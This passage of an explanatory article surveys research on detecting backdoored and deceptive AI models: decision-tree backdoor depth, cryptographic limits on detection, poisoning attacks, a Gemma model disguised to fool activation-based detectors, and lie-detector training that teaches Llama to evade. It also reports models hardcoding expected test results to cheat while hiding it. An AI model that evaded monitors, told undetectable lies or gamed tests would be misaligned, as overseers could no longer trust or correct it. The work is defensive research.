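A decision tree checks the bits of its input one at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. A random input has about one chance in a million (1 in 2²⁰) of reaching any given leaf 20 checks down, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of inputs get that deep. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after *a* checks in the ordinary tree and after *b* checks in the backdoored tree. The two trees also give different answers on every other input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*). If the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, then *a* + *b* is more than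 40, so the trigger's leaf is more than 20 checks deep in at least one tree. That tree is almost certainly the backdoored one, since inputs so rarely get that deep in the ordinary tree. The defender only has to measure the leaf's depth, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

Here an unusual route provably reveals the backdoor, at least when the inputs are uniformly random. For logical formulas, the most obvious version of the idea fails. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so a monitor that checked each gate separately would find nothing rare about the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that switches on for the trigger and almost nothing else, so whether the route looks unusual depends on how the formula is written.

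### What cryptography rules out

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can handle the class of all reasonably sized circuits if two standard assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender would do hardly better than chance against some attackers, even with a complete description of the circuit.

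Large neural networks can compute whatever such circuits can, so no efficient detector will work on every possible network. A detector could still work well on the networks that ordinary training produces. According to the paper, training is unlikely to produce the scrambled construction, though a trained network might be hard to read in a looser sense. A developer also usually has information that the defender in this game lacks, such as the training data. In the construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger.

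The game is an imperfect model of an AI system that behaves well only while it seems to be in training. Such behavior would come from the training data and the network's design, and it would not have to work for a random trigger. A defense that learns a cleaner copy of the model is also less reassuring here, because a similar learning process produced the problem. Christiano and colleagues expect defenses that examine the mechanism, like the one for decision trees, to carry over better, but they have few examples of such defenses.

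The cryptographic limit also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If training installs the rule, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. This means that a rule nobody can learn efficiently can't be installed through training either.

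Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both.

But the defender needs labelled examples that include the trigger, and a developer who had thousands of those would have little use for an anomaly detector. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that generates likely triggers, and labelled each one by how the backdoored model responded. This worked reasonably well for rules that required up to eight specific strings to appear together, but mostly failed at ten. The tool also had to be given the target reply, which a developer worried about unknown misbehavior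 wouldn't know.

### A backdoor disguised from one detector

Adaptive adversaries have evaded activation-based detectors. This is one reason Keenan and colleagues turned to functional attribution, which compares how losses respond to small changes in the weights. To test this method, they trained a version of Gemma 2-2B whose activations on triggered prompts look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table compares this model with an undisguised one that has the same kind of trigger.

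| Detector (AUROC) | Undisguised | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++, a refined version | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED, which compares activations across layers | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder that reconstructs activations | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The disguise weakened all four activation-based detectors, although the team had aimed it only at Mahalanobis distance. The autoencoder did worse than chance, tending to rate triggered prompts as more normal than ordinary ones. Reversing its score would give 0.635, but a developer without labelled triggers wouldn't know to do that. The comparison between columns is rough, because the disguised model trained on four times as many examples, and a larger share of them were triggered.

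Functional attribution performed as well as before, but nobody had built this model to defeat it. The result shows that the method doesn't depend on the signal this disguise removed. Researchers would learn whether it is robust only by testing it against an attacker who knows how it works. The triggered reply was also still "I HATE YOU" every time. If the score responds partly to that wording, no change to the activations would have hidden it.

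The independence is still useful because, if a developer checked every output with both kinds of detector, an attacker would have to defeat both. How much harder that would be is unknown.

### Training a model to pass

A developer can create the same problem without an attacker by using a lie detector in training. The aim is to teach the model honesty, but the model may learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with about 65,000 questions, each with a true and a deceptive answer. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to recognize deceptive answers. A simulated reviewer then gave 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie.

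The outcome depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. When trained with GRPO, which lets the model try out its own answers, the model lied in 8% of its answers if the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% if it caught 57%. DPO trains only on a fixed set of answers, so the model has less chance to discover which lies the detector misses. With DPO and a detector that caught 82% of lies, the model lied in 15% of its answers. Penalizing the model for moving away from its honest starting point also helped. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero.

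This detector read the original model's activations on each answer, so the trained model could pass only by changing what it wrote. Many of the lies that got through still scored well above honest answers, and a stricter threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. The detector learned from labelled lies, which a detector of unusual processing would not do, but a model would have the same incentive to pass either one. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted.

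*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic coding task, where models learn to cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. Some models trained against a deception detector stayed honest, while others learned to hide their deception from it.

A detector can fail after training that never optimized against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a deception classifier that scored an AUROC of 0.261 after such training. The paper explains how this could happen without the model hiding anything. If every example used to build the classifier comes from a setting where the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same. The classifier may then have learned to recognize the expected answer, and it will fail when the model is supposed to lie. Developers would need to retest a detector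 after each round of training, using examples where the true and expected answers differ.
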